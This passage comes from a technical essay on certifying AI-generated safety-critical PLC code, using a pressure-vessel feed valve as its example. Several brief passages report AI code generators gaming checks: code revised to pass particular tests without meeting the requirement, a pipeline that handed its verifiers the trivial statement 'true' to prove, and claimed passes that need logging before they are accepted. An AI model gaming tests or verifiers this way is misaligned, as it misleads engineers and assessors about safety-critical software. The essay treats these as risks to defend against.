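Perhaps engineers could skip the argument about methods and simply test the finished program until they are sure of it. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated requests to a model, except that *p* is now the probability that one finished program fails on a randomly chosen demand, independently of earlier ones. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit *p*₀, testers need a run so long that a program exactly at the limit would survive it at most one time in twenty:

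(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*₀), or about 3/*p*₀.

This gives 2,995 demands for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. One failure ends the run, and the count restarts from zero after a correction.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli replace the power with an exponential for functions that act continuously, like the one EL-Sayed applies to a tool's history of use. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ per hour, testers need about 3/λ failure-free hours. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million per hour therefore takes about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. The table gives the testing needed to show that a function is just inside each SIL band.

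| SIL | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Failure-free years of continuous operation, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 44 | 34 |
| 2 | 299 | 459 | 340 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 34,000 |

At one overpressure a year, the feed valve would need three centuries of operation to demonstrate SIL 2. The guidance in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 is stricter. Its table gives about 3,000 demands for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, enough to demonstrate the strict end of the SIL 2 band. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table.

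Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. If the target is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts a thousand hours, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the observer believed before the test. Evidence about the development process is supposed to justify that prior belief, but for generated code that evidence is in dispute.

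### What cheap simulation changes

The feed valve's program is small, however, and testers can simulate overpressures far faster than a plant produces them. At one second per simulated demand, 2,995 demands take 50 minutes and 29,956 take a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli concede that such testing can work for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test each, could be shown to meet an aircraft-style target of 10⁻⁹ in about 16 days. They thought such systems too rare among real-time applications to matter much, but a shutdown that acts once a year is close to their example.

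Simulation helps less with continuous functions. Ten thousand simulated controllers would accumulate 3,400 years of operation in about four months, but Daniels and Tudor object that many short runs do not show what happens in a long one. They describe a program with a 16-bit counter that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next.

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They argue that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each outcome was correct. In the feed valve example, suppose the person or model that builds the simulator also wrongly believes that the transmitters span 0 to 20 bar. The simulator turns 16 bar into 80% of full signal, the program trips at 80%, and it passes all 29,956 test demands. In the plant, where the span is 25 bar, the valve stays open at 18 bar.

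Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the conditions under which the arithmetic holds. The inputs in service must follow the same distribution as the inputs in the test ("Not merely similar; but identical"). The testers must detect every failure. The program must also start each demand from a known state, or behave as if it did. The last condition is manageable for the feed valve, even though the program stores a trip from one scan to the next, because testers can count the whole episode, from normal running to the operator's reset, as a single demand. Matching the distribution is much harder. No plant has records of 300 overpressures in one vessel, so the testers have to invent how fast the pressure rises, which transmitters fail and in what order.

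Hidden dependencies can also spoil the result. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor take difficulties like these as reasons to distrust most statistical claims about software. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the conditions of the method and so do not refute it. Ladkin, who gives generated code a quick "no", therefore defends statistical testing, though he and Littlewood warn that it is rarely sufficient alone. IEC 61508-3 recommends such testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. For a small shutdown program, I think a few thousand well-designed simulated demands are worth having at any SIL to support the documentation,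 which the engineers must still produce.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure probability

Model developers usually report the share of test tasks that a model gets right. A score of 95% on a programming benchmark means that the model wrote a correct program for 95% of the tasks. This is different from a 5% probability of failure on demand, which would mean that a single program fails on 5% of the demands made on it.

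Suppose a model writes correct shutdown programs 95% of the time. If each incorrect program fails on every demand, the average probability of failure on demand across all the programs is 0.05. If each incorrect program fails on one demand in a thousand, the average is 0.00005. The model's score is 95% in both cases. Neither average describes the individual program for the feed valve, which either contains the span error or doesn't.

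A program that passes a benchmark may still be faulty. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 69 programs from a NASA specification for a missile-interception decision. Of these, 48 passed all 200 cases in a screening test. By the formula above, 200 passes show with 95% confidence only that a program fails on fewer than about 1.5% of inputs. The researchers then ran each of the 48 on a million random inputs, compared the answers with those of a reference program, and found an average of 387 failures.

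That is about 4 in 10,000, far better than the screen could have shown, and as a probability of failure on demand it would fall in the SIL 3 band. But the researchers drew the inputs uniformly at random, unlike real demands, and many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A plant whose demands fell mostly in those parts would see a much higher failure rate. Taking a majority vote of three generated programs cut the average to 131 failures. But two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent, so engineers cannot multiply the programs' failure rates to reach a higher SIL.

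A model's track record is better suited to a different quantity, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection: the chance that a program has no faults at all. Their 1993 paper gives a simple estimate. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If a model has written 98 perfect shutdown programs, the next is perfect with probability 0.99. Averaged over many plants, such programs would fail on at most one demand in a hundred, which looks like SIL 2. But any one plant has a 1% chance of getting a faulty program, which might be one that never closes the valve. Someone would also first have to show that each of the 98 earlier programs was perfect, which is the same problem as showing it for the new one.

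### Documents that people check and sign

If testing cannot stand in for the documents, engineers might let a model draft them too. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on using models in systems engineering, argues that this fits existing practice because safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified internal workings if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. It proposes that a named person make every assertion that enters the project's record. Engineers would also record their reasons as they make decisions, whereas many projects now reconstruct them for the certification review. Requiring a named person is a good answer to Ladkin's remark about hallucinated compliance, since the assessor would be relying on a person's word.

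Rob Alexander, who lectures at the University of York, gives a reason to doubt that a signature is enough. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), he writes that hazard lists, fault trees and safety cases are valuable mainly for what people learn while making them, and that nobody can judge from the result alone how well that learning went. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) adds that entries a model drafts for a failure analysis can be plausible but wrong, so experts have to validate them to a level of confidence that matches the target integrity level. The paper calls this a "meta-certification challenge".

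For the feed valve, a model that used the wrong span could write a design specification, a traceability table and a test plan that all agree with one another and with the program. A reviewer would not find the error by comparing these documents, but an engineer who had to work out the scaling from the transmitter's data sheet probably would.

Alexander's objection is strongest for hazard analysis and specification, and much weaker for version lists and test logs, where most of the value is in the result. This gives engineers who want to use a model some guidance on what to work out themselves: the requirement, the facts about the plant and the expected outcome of each test. Jones observes in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that with language models the question of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. If people write and understand those documents and the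 model supplies only the ladder diagram, Ladkin's stated reason for the quick "no" mostly no longer applies, but the engineers still have to show that they can find the model's mistakes in the diagram.

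## The view that generated code can be certified like code written by a person

Many engineers would treat a model's ladder diagram like any programmer's first draft if they wrote the requirement, design specification and test plan themselves. IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to measure how often a particular programmer makes mistakes. A plant can have a recent graduate write the code under supervision, and that draft may well contain the wrong transmitter span or omit the rule about faulty transmitters. The reviews, analyses and tests in the standard's life cycle exist because people make such mistakes, and a reviewer compares a rung with the requirement in the same way whether a person or a model drew it.

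The standard sets competence requirements, which a model cannot meet. Supporters of this view answer that the engineer who adopts the draft meets them. Even if an assessor classes the model as a T3 tool, the engineers' checks of the finished program remain the main evidence.

### Who holds this view

Makers of code analysis tools state this view most plainly. Qt's *Axivion and AI* advertises a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. Qt applies the same rules to all code and gives AI-generated contributions "no special treatment or exemptions". Parasoft's *AI-Generated Code for Critical Systems* calls for the same rigorous verification as for human-written software. IAR's *AI writes the code. Who guarantees the quality?* uses the slogan "AI suggests, the developer reviews, C-STAT verifies", referring to IAR's own analyser. According to eeNews Europe, the test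 tool maker Vector takes the same position. LDRA's *The impact of AI/ML on qualifying safety-critical software* deals mostly with AI inside products, but it argues that existing practices for risk analysis and separation still apply. It also notes that an international scheme for medical software assigns risk classes regardless of how developers made the software.

All five companies sell the checks they recommend. That doesn't make them wrong, and a vendor could probably earn just as much by claiming that generated code needs special new tools. By IAR's own estimate, verification and validation take up 40% or more of research and development spending in safety-critical programmes. This is a problem for anyone hoping to save money, because a model speeds up the writing but sends more code into verification and validation.

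Engineers who don't sell analysis tools have said much the same. For *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (2025), Nouri, Andersson and colleagues interviewed 11 experts at two carmakers, who had 12 years of experience on average. When discussing the complaint that models write incorrect or unsafe code, all of them saw similar problems in code written by people, and they suggested testing and reviewing both in much the way companies do today. The experts also had some interest in the answer, because they had just watched a demonstration of a code generator that could save their employers work.

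In the System Safety mailing list thread *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Steve Tockey argues that models can be expected to make mistakes similar to people's because they learned common defects from existing code. Tockey also argues that people and models need equally detailed specifications to write correct code. If Tockey is right, reviewers already know many of the mistakes to look for.

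### From the requirement to an assessed program

Because the evidence that Analog Devices describes builds up over the whole life cycle, a workflow for generated code has to leave a record at every stage. For the feed valve it could go like this:

1. An engineer writes the requirement and collects the facts about the plant. The transmitters span 0 to 25 bar and the controller represents that span as 0 to 10,000, so the limit of 16 bar is 6,400.
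2. A second person, working only from those documents, writes the tests and their expected results. One test sets two transmitters to 7,200, which is 18 bar, and expects the valve to close.
3. The first engineer gives the model the requirement, the plant facts and a list of permitted blocks, and saves the exact prompt.
4. The model returns a draft. The safety PLC's programming software checks that it compiles and uses only permitted blocks.
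5. The engineer reads every rung, corrects the draft and adopts it by name.
6. An independent reviewer compares the diagram with the requirement and the plant facts.
7. Testers run the tests in simulation and on the controller, and trace each result to a sentence of the requirement.
8. The team files the model's name and version, the date, the prompt, the untouched draft and the corrections with the rest of the safety documents. The assessor examines all of it.

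The saved prompt is useful, but a reviewer can misuse it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave software practitioners code labelled with the supposed tool version, the date and the prompt. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Treating the prompt as a requirement would be a mistake for the feed valve, because if the engineer had typed the wrong span into the prompt, the ladder diagram would match it and still be wrong.

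Parasoft adds a loop between the draft and its adoption, in which analysis tools find violations and the model uses the diagnostics to revise the code until it passes. This works well for coding rules, but with functional tests the model may produce code that passes the particular tests without meeting the requirement. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built such a loop for C++ cruise control software at the Technical University of Munich. They withheld the details of failed unit tests from the model for this reason. The feed valve's engineers could do the same, or keep a separate set of tests that they never give the model.

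### Trials with driving functions and coding rules

The industrial studies closest to this workflow come from Volvo Cars and its university partners. They concern Python code for cars rather than PLC programs, and the models are several generations old. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) gave four tasks to an April 2024 version of GPT-4 and to five smaller open models. Each model wrote 20 programs for each task. A program counted as successful only if it ran without manual changes and passed every test in a traffic simulator.

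| Task | GPT-4 successes out of 20 | Best open model out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Change lane to the right if another vehicle is in the same lane | 18 | at most 2 |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | 3 |
| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

For the two harder tasks, the researchers simulated a car that cuts in and brakes 0.4 seconds ahead, and also quiet roads where any lane change or braking would be a fault. Some programs reversed when the requirement said to brake. Others assumed that the first car in a list was the one in front, or divided by the difference in speed between two cars without allowing for zero. Several of GPT-4's programs changed lane too late because the model had set a poor threshold. The researchers had deliberately given it no hints about thresholds. The span and the limit at the feed valve are numbers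 of this kind.

The interview study used the same simulator and allowed one correction of each failed program. The model received the faulty code and a plain-language report made from the simulator's logs. After correction, 5 of GPT-4's 14 failed programs for the speed task passed, as did one more for the collision task. Some corrections made the code worse. Three of the corrected collision programs would not run, and three more crashed in some scenarios. The pipeline detected these regressions and kept the better version. Nouri and colleagues proposed the tool for the concept phase, and its users would still have to review the code and put any production software through the full process.

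These results fit the same-checks argument in one respect, since an automatic test rejected 19 of 20 first drafts of the hardest function without anyone reading them. They provide much less evidence about the programs that passed. Even if the seven scenarios had been drawn at random from real traffic, passing all seven would show with 95% confidence only that a program fails less than about 35% of the time.

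Static analysers can catch violations of coding rules such as MISRA C++, which bans ambiguous and unsafe constructs in safety-critical C++. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots of that time to write code "100% compliant" with MISRA C++ for a checksum, a number used to detect whether data has changed in transit. None of the five produced compliant code.

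| Chatbot | Lines of code | Rule violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The ranking means little, because Umer took one answer from each chatbot to one prompt, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. The study also didn't compare the chatbots' code with code written by programmers. It does show that instructing the chatbots to comply was not enough, and that an analyser, which applies the same checks whoever wrote the code, found the violations. When Umer pointed out one of them to ChatGPT, the chatbot fixed it. But the code with the fewest violations did not compile, and a program can obey every MISRA rule and still do the wrong thing. For example, the rules would allow a limit of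 8,000 in the feed valve's program, where the correct limit is 6,400.

### Why equal checks can leave unequal risks

How many faulty programs get through a check depends on how many went in. Let *f* be the share of drafts that are faulty and *m* the probability that the checks miss a faulty one. If correct drafts always pass, the share of faulty programs among those that pass is

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*).

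An assessor who accepts identical checks for human-written and generated code accepts very different risks if the two sources produce faulty drafts at very different rates. If the checks miss 2% of faulty drafts and one draft in ten is faulty, about 1 in 450 of the programs that pass will be faulty. If 19 in 20 drafts are faulty, as with GPT-4's first attempts at the collision task, more than one in four of the programs that pass will be faulty.

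If a newer model writes simple shutdown logic with a lower *f* than the plant's own programmers do, the same checks also leave less risk than before. Supporters of the view can accept models that are no better than people, as long as the checks reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. But they need to know *m*, which may differ between people's mistakes and a model's.

### How well people review generated code

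Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe a model wrote it. Practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker followed their gaze. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages, which varied between participants, to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed, and 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code.

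That is mildly reassuring, since the label did not make anyone careless. But Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files without measuring how many the participants found, so it is not known whether the extra time helped them find more.

Everyday practice is worse. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI to write software, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, while 21% used peer review and 27% used unit tests. Nearly all (99%) had accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% had let AI solve a problem that they then did not understand. These are only habits. An engineer can read all of a short ladder diagram, and a safety project requires review. The respondents might also have reported accepting plenty of buggy code from colleagues, if asked. Still, engineers who work this way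 on other projects may do the same with the code for the feed valve.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's answer, and extra help from a model doesn't necessarily correct it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The experts found more minor issues but no more of the severe ones, and they saved no time. Generated tests need the same caution as generated code. A test contains an assertion, which states the result the program should give, and programmers judge generated assertions poorly and with too much confidence, according to *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

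A plant can measure how often its reviewers catch faulty code. In Nouri and colleagues' proposed process, engineers sometimes receive programs that have already failed in simulation, to test whether the engineers reject them. Suppose the feed valve's reviewers examine 20 diagrams known to be faulty, mixed in with good ones, and reject 18. Their true detection rate is then at least about 70%, with 95% confidence. This would be better evidence for an assessor than a signature, provided the planted faults resemble the model's real mistakes, which makes a wrong threshold a better choice than a missing bracket.

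### Whether a second model helps

Having a different model write or review the program is a weaker check than it seems, because different models can make the same mistake. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, two conditions in a missile-interception task required the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The same shortcut appeared in programs by agents from different companies and in different programming languages. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

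Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same tendency with 12 mostly older or smaller models on 224 programming-contest problems. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should fail

*F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

tests together, on average. Two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should thus share about 0.9 failures. The average excess in the study was about two standard deviations, which in this example would mean 2.3 shared failures. The overlap was larger still for unusual inputs, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, and safety functions often have to act on just such values.

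The researchers also let groups of three programs vote. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, while groups from a single model achieved 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Adding a program from a second model is therefore better than adding another from the first, but it is far from an independent check. Failures overlapped much less for some pairs of models than for others, so a team that wants a second model should choose it by testing how often it fails in the same places as the first.

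People share mistakes too. In the original 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote the missile program without communicating, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. This supports the view that generated code needs no separate standard, but it also means that using separate authors has never fully protected against shared mistakes.

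### One misreading in both the code and the tests

The danger is greatest when one model writes both the program and its tests. For example, the feed valve must stay closed "until an operator presses reset and fewer than two transmitters read high", but this requirement doesn't specify whether a jammed reset button counts as a press. If it does, the valve reopens by itself as soon as the pressure falls; otherwise, the operator must press reset again after the pressure has fallen. A model that takes the first reading can write a program that reopens the valve and a test that expects it to reopen. The test passes, and a report shows that it exercised the relevant rung.

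A model tends to stay with its first reading because each piece of text it produces depends on the text before it, so a faulty program influences the tests written after it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write ten Python solutions to each task in three standard collections. They kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, discarded those with obvious faults, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote beforehand. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

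Writing the tests before the code is an easy improvement, but those tests still missed three in four faults. The faults were deliberately hard and the models were mostly small, so the percentages won't apply to a ladder diagram and a current model, though the direction of the effect probably will. The usual measures of test quality don't reveal this problem either. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation scores well because it passes on the faulty code and covers it.

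Supporters of the same-checks view can reasonably reply that different authors should write the code and the tests, and that every test should be derived from the requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gives this some support. Five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from the requirement alone, and their answers were closer to the requirement than to the program under test. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that tests based on a written specification caught more faults, though too few to rely on, and concluded that people must check the expected results. The engineering consultancy LHP warns carmakers that a generated unit test needs further analysis before it can serve as evidence at the higher integrity levels of ISO 26262, unless it was written from a specified, traceable test condition.

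For the feed valve, a person can do this work without a model. Each of the three transmitters is normal, high or faulty, which gives 27 combinations. A trip may or may not be stored, and the reset button may or may not be down, which brings the total to 108. In 80 of these, at least two transmitters count as high, so the valve must be closed. An engineer could fill in the table in an afternoon, then add tests for the scaling, the timing and sequences such as a jammed button. To fill in the row for "trip stored, button down, pressure normal", the engineer would have to ask what the requirement means.

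For a plant-wide shutdown system with hundreds of inputs, nobody can write such a table, so engineers must choose which cases to test. A person and two different models working from the same requirement can also misread it in the same way. Tockey notes that the most common defects in the human experiment included boundary cases that the specification had left open. An independent reviewer should therefore examine the requirement before anyone asks for a draft, because using separate authors cannot correct a mistake in the requirement they share.

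## The view that a machine-checked proof can replace trust in the author

Reviews and tests miss some faulty programs, so it matters how often the author writes one. If a fraction *f* of drafts are faulty and the checks miss a fraction *m* of those, the faulty share of accepted programs is *fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*). If the checks miss nothing, this share is zero, and a model that gets half its drafts wrong leaves no more risk in the plant than a careful engineer does.

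Supporters of formal verification think a machine-checked proof can replace trust in a program's author for safety properties that engineers state precisely. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies such a property. Software can check the proof, and a checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. If a sound checker accepts a proof that the feed valve closes on every sequence of inputs that calls for it, an assessor has little reason to care whether a new engineer, an experienced one or a language model wrote the program.

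Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, prefers generated code that comes with a proof to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". Kleppmann also thinks writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because nonsense does little harm when the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so its users don't have to trust everything the model produces. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites as a precedent CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct with the proof assistant Rocq. An engineer who uses CompCert can rely on the proof without knowing how good its programmers were.

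Model checking is a common method for verifying controller programs, and it needs no handwritten proof. A model checker searches all the behaviours of a model of the program. It either shows that a property always holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks the property.

### Checking a draft for the feed valve

Suppose a language model returns the following draft in Structured Text. The limit of 16 bar corresponds to 6,400 on the controller's scale of 0 to 10,000. The sign `:=` stores a value in a variable.

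```
High1 := (P1 > 6400) OR Fault1;
High2 := (P2 > 6400) OR Fault2;
High3 := (P3 > 6400) OR Fault3;
TwoHigh := (High1 AND High2) OR (High1 AND High3)
           OR (High2 AND High3);

Press := Reset AND ResetWas;   (* button on for two scans *)
ResetWas := Reset;

IF TwoHigh THEN Trip := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Press   THEN Trip := FALSE; END_IF;

ValveOpen := NOT Trip;
```

The program keeps `Trip` and `ResetWas` from one scan to the next, and both start as false. It counts the reset button as pressed only after two scans in a row, so that brief electrical noise cannot reset the trip. The draft looks reasonable and passes the obvious test, in which the valve closes when two readings rise and opens again once they fall and the operator presses reset.

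The safety property is:

> At the end of every scan, if at least two of the three transmitters read above 6,400 or are faulty, `ValveOpen` is false.

The property refers to the transmitters themselves, not the program's variable `TwoHigh`. If it used `TwoHigh`, a draft with a limit of 8,000 would satisfy it.

Testing every input is infeasible because three readings from 0 to 10,000, three fault signals and a button give about 16 trillion combinations in a single scan. The 108-row table that an engineer could write by hand covers them only if the comparisons with 6,400 are right. A model checker instead treats each input as an unknown that can take any value at the start of each scan, as the verification tool ESBMC-PLC does for ladder diagrams. A solver then looks for values that break the property. For this draft, it could return the following two scans.

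| Scan | Readings | Reset button | `Trip` after the `TwoHigh` line | `Trip` after the `Press` line | Valve at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200; 7,200; 5,000 | on | true | true | closed |
| 2 | 7,200; 7,200; 5,000 | on | true | false | open |

Two transmitters read 18 bar throughout. In the second scan, the program sets the trip, clears it on the next line, and opens the valve. The valve stays open while the operator holds the button, so a jammed button would keep it open indefinitely. In a ladder diagram, the same mistake would be a reset coil on the rung below a set coil.

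To repair the draft, the engineer swaps the two lines:

```
IF Press   THEN Trip := FALSE; END_IF;
IF TwoHigh THEN Trip := TRUE;  END_IF;
```

Now the high pressure takes precedence whenever both conditions hold. This kind of mistake is not unique to language models. The stairwell-light program that ships with one commercial controller board contains a set coil and a reset coil that act in the same scan, so its push buttons can never turn the light on.

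The property doesn't restrict when the valve may reopen, and a program that never opened it would also pass. The engineer therefore needs a second property, that a closed valve opens only in a scan where `Press` is true and fewer than two transmitters count as high. The repaired program satisfies that too. But if the button has jammed, the program still reopens the valve by itself after the pressure falls, and the checker will report this only if someone decides that it is wrong and writes a property that forbids it.

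### Bounded checking and k-induction

The simplest way to search is to limit the number of scans. Let *s*₀ be the stored values at the start, *x*ₙ the inputs in scan *n*, and *T* the effect of running the program once. Then

*s*ₙ = *T*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ).

In a bounded check, the solver searches for inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ that break the property within the first *n* scans. For the faulty draft, it finds no counterexample with *n* = 1, because `Press` cannot be true in the first scan. With *n* = 2, it finds the one in the table.

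A bounded check of the repaired program finds no failure in the first *n* scans, however large *n* is, but it can't rule out a failure on the next one. At 10 milliseconds per scan, checking 1,000 scans covers only ten seconds of operation, and a safety controller runs for years.

k-induction closes this gap with two checks:

1. Starting from *s*₀, the property holds in each of the first *k* scans.
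2. Starting from any stored values at all, if the property holds in *k* scans in a row, it also holds in the next one.

If both succeed, the property holds on every scan the controller will ever run. The repaired program needs only *k* = 1, and the proof is short. Whatever `Trip` and `ResetWas` contained before the scan, two high readings make the last `IF` set `Trip`, and the line after it closes the valve.

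The second check can fail for a correct program because it also considers stored values that the program never reaches. Suppose a machine's step number starts at 0, and the program adds 1 to it unless it is 2, in which case the program resets it to 0. The number never reaches 5, but with *k* = 1 the check fails because 4 is an allowed value and leads to 5. With *k* = 2 it fails again because 3 and 4 are both allowed and lead to 5. With *k* = 3 it succeeds because no value leads to 3, so three allowed values in a row can't lead to 5. A larger *k* often helps, but not always, and engineers sometimes have to supply extra facts about the stored values.

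### The first pipelines for controller code

A counterexample is also useful feedback for a language model because it shows exactly which inputs cause the fault. Several research groups have built programs that pass counterexamples back to the model and ask for a correction.

In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) had a language model plan the program as states and transitions, then write it in Structured Text. A compiler checked the text, and the pipeline returned errors to the model one at a time, since a single missing semicolon can cause several more. The model also translated the plant's requirements into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker, and the pipeline returned any violations to the language model. An engineer could step in at any round.

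Fakih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Code Llama on 40 files from OSCAT, a public library of controller code. They also trained the Code Llama models on 596 other files from the library. They report that the pipeline raised the "generation success rate", the share of programs that compiled, from 47% to 72%. The larger Code Llama model did best, at 72.5%, with extra training and compiler feedback. They don't report the share of programs that passed the model checker, although they did run verified code for a small warehouse on a Siemens controller. Experts rated the correctness of GPT-4's code at 2.25 out of 10 without the pipeline and 7.75 with it, a large improvement, but these ratings are still opinions.

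Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Agents4PLC* that LLM4PLC verified the design but not the code. This matters for the feed valve because a design could correctly give high pressure priority over the reset button while the code has the two lines in the wrong order. Agents4PLC uses separate agents to plan, write, debug and validate the program, and checks the code with PLCverif, a tool that translates controller code for model checkers. With GPT-4o, every program in the 23-task test set compiled, but the pass rate was only 50% on the easy tasks and 28.6% on the medium ones.

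This view depends on a "pass" being trustworthy, so low pass rates are less of a problem for it than they first appear. A pipeline that solves half its tasks and rejects the other half wastes some computer time, but it installs no faulty code.

### FORGE and its three verifiers

The clearest evidence that verifiers improve a model's code comes from outside PLC programming. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called FORGE in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java for robots. The model has to keep to a restricted style of Java, from which FORGE can extract a state machine, meaning a set of operating modes with rules for moving between them. Three verifiers then examine the result:

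- Dafny checks a contract for each transition, which states what must be true before and after it.
- FDR4 looks for deadlocks, where the program can do nothing further, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts about the stored values always hold.

FORGE turns each failure into an instruction that points to the Java lines responsible. The developer never has to read the formal models.

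The researchers tried it on a small ground robot with 23 requirements, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle with 51, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks with 81. Others had designed all three systems, but the researchers had to write the structured requirements themselves, which they say took considerable effort. In 30 single attempts without feedback, no program passed all the checks, and 11 did not compile. With feedback, all 15 runs passed after two or three rounds.

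In another 15 runs, Wei and colleagues gave the model the compiler's and the extraction tools' messages but withheld the verifiers' results. Every run ended with a program that failed at least one verifier, so these messages alone were not enough, even for a recent model. The verifiers also caught different faults. For example, only Isabelle reported that the leak-seeking robot's final mode was empty.

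An earlier version of FORGE sometimes gave the verifiers the statement "true" to prove, which any program satisfies. The researchers strengthened the statements and added an audit that rejects trivial ones. But FORGE builds the Dafny contracts from the Java program, so if the model wrote 8,000 where the requirement meant 6,400, the contract would probably also contain 8,000. The contracts can reveal that one branch prevents another from working, as in the faulty feed valve draft, but catching a number that was wrong from the start takes a property that comes from the requirement.

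### SemaPLC and the meaning of a pass

In the newest of these pipelines for controller code, the model does not see the properties used to grade its programs. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which comes from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. An agent writes Structured Text, reviews it against a checklist, compiles it and runs a test copy with forced inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier results, and the system accepts a claimed pass only if the check is recorded in its log. Each check allows at most two repairs, and if the program still fails, the system reports the task as incomplete.

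Afterwards, PLCverif and nuXmv grade the program against properties that the agent has never seen. The researchers tested seven models from five companies on 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC project, with 607 properties. They also ran the older pipelines with the same models, along with AutoPLC, which relies on worked examples and compiler feedback.

| Pipeline | Feedback while writing | Average pass rate, seven models | With GPT-5.5 | With the weakest model |
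|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Compiler and model checker | 30.2% | 44.4% | 13.7% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 62.4% | 79.5% | 49.6% |
| Agents4PLC | Compiler and model checker | 63.9% | 78.6% | 53.8% |
| SemaPLC without its tools | None | 55.3% | 71.8% | 34.2% |
| SemaPLC | Checklist, compiler and test runs | 72.6% | 82.1% | 67.5% |

On average, 99.2% of SemaPLC's programs compiled, so again most of the failures came after compilation. AutoPLC and Agents4PLC score almost the same, although only Agents4PLC has a model checker in its loop. The comparison doesn't show how much the checker helped, because the pipelines differ in other ways and Tu and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

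A "pass" in this table also means less than a safety engineer would expect, because a program needs to satisfy only 80% of its properties, the threshold used in Agents4PLC. The average task has about five properties, so a program can violate one of five and still pass. For the feed valve, the violated property could be the one that requires the valve to close. An assessor would need all the safety properties to hold, and the study does not report how many programs achieved that.

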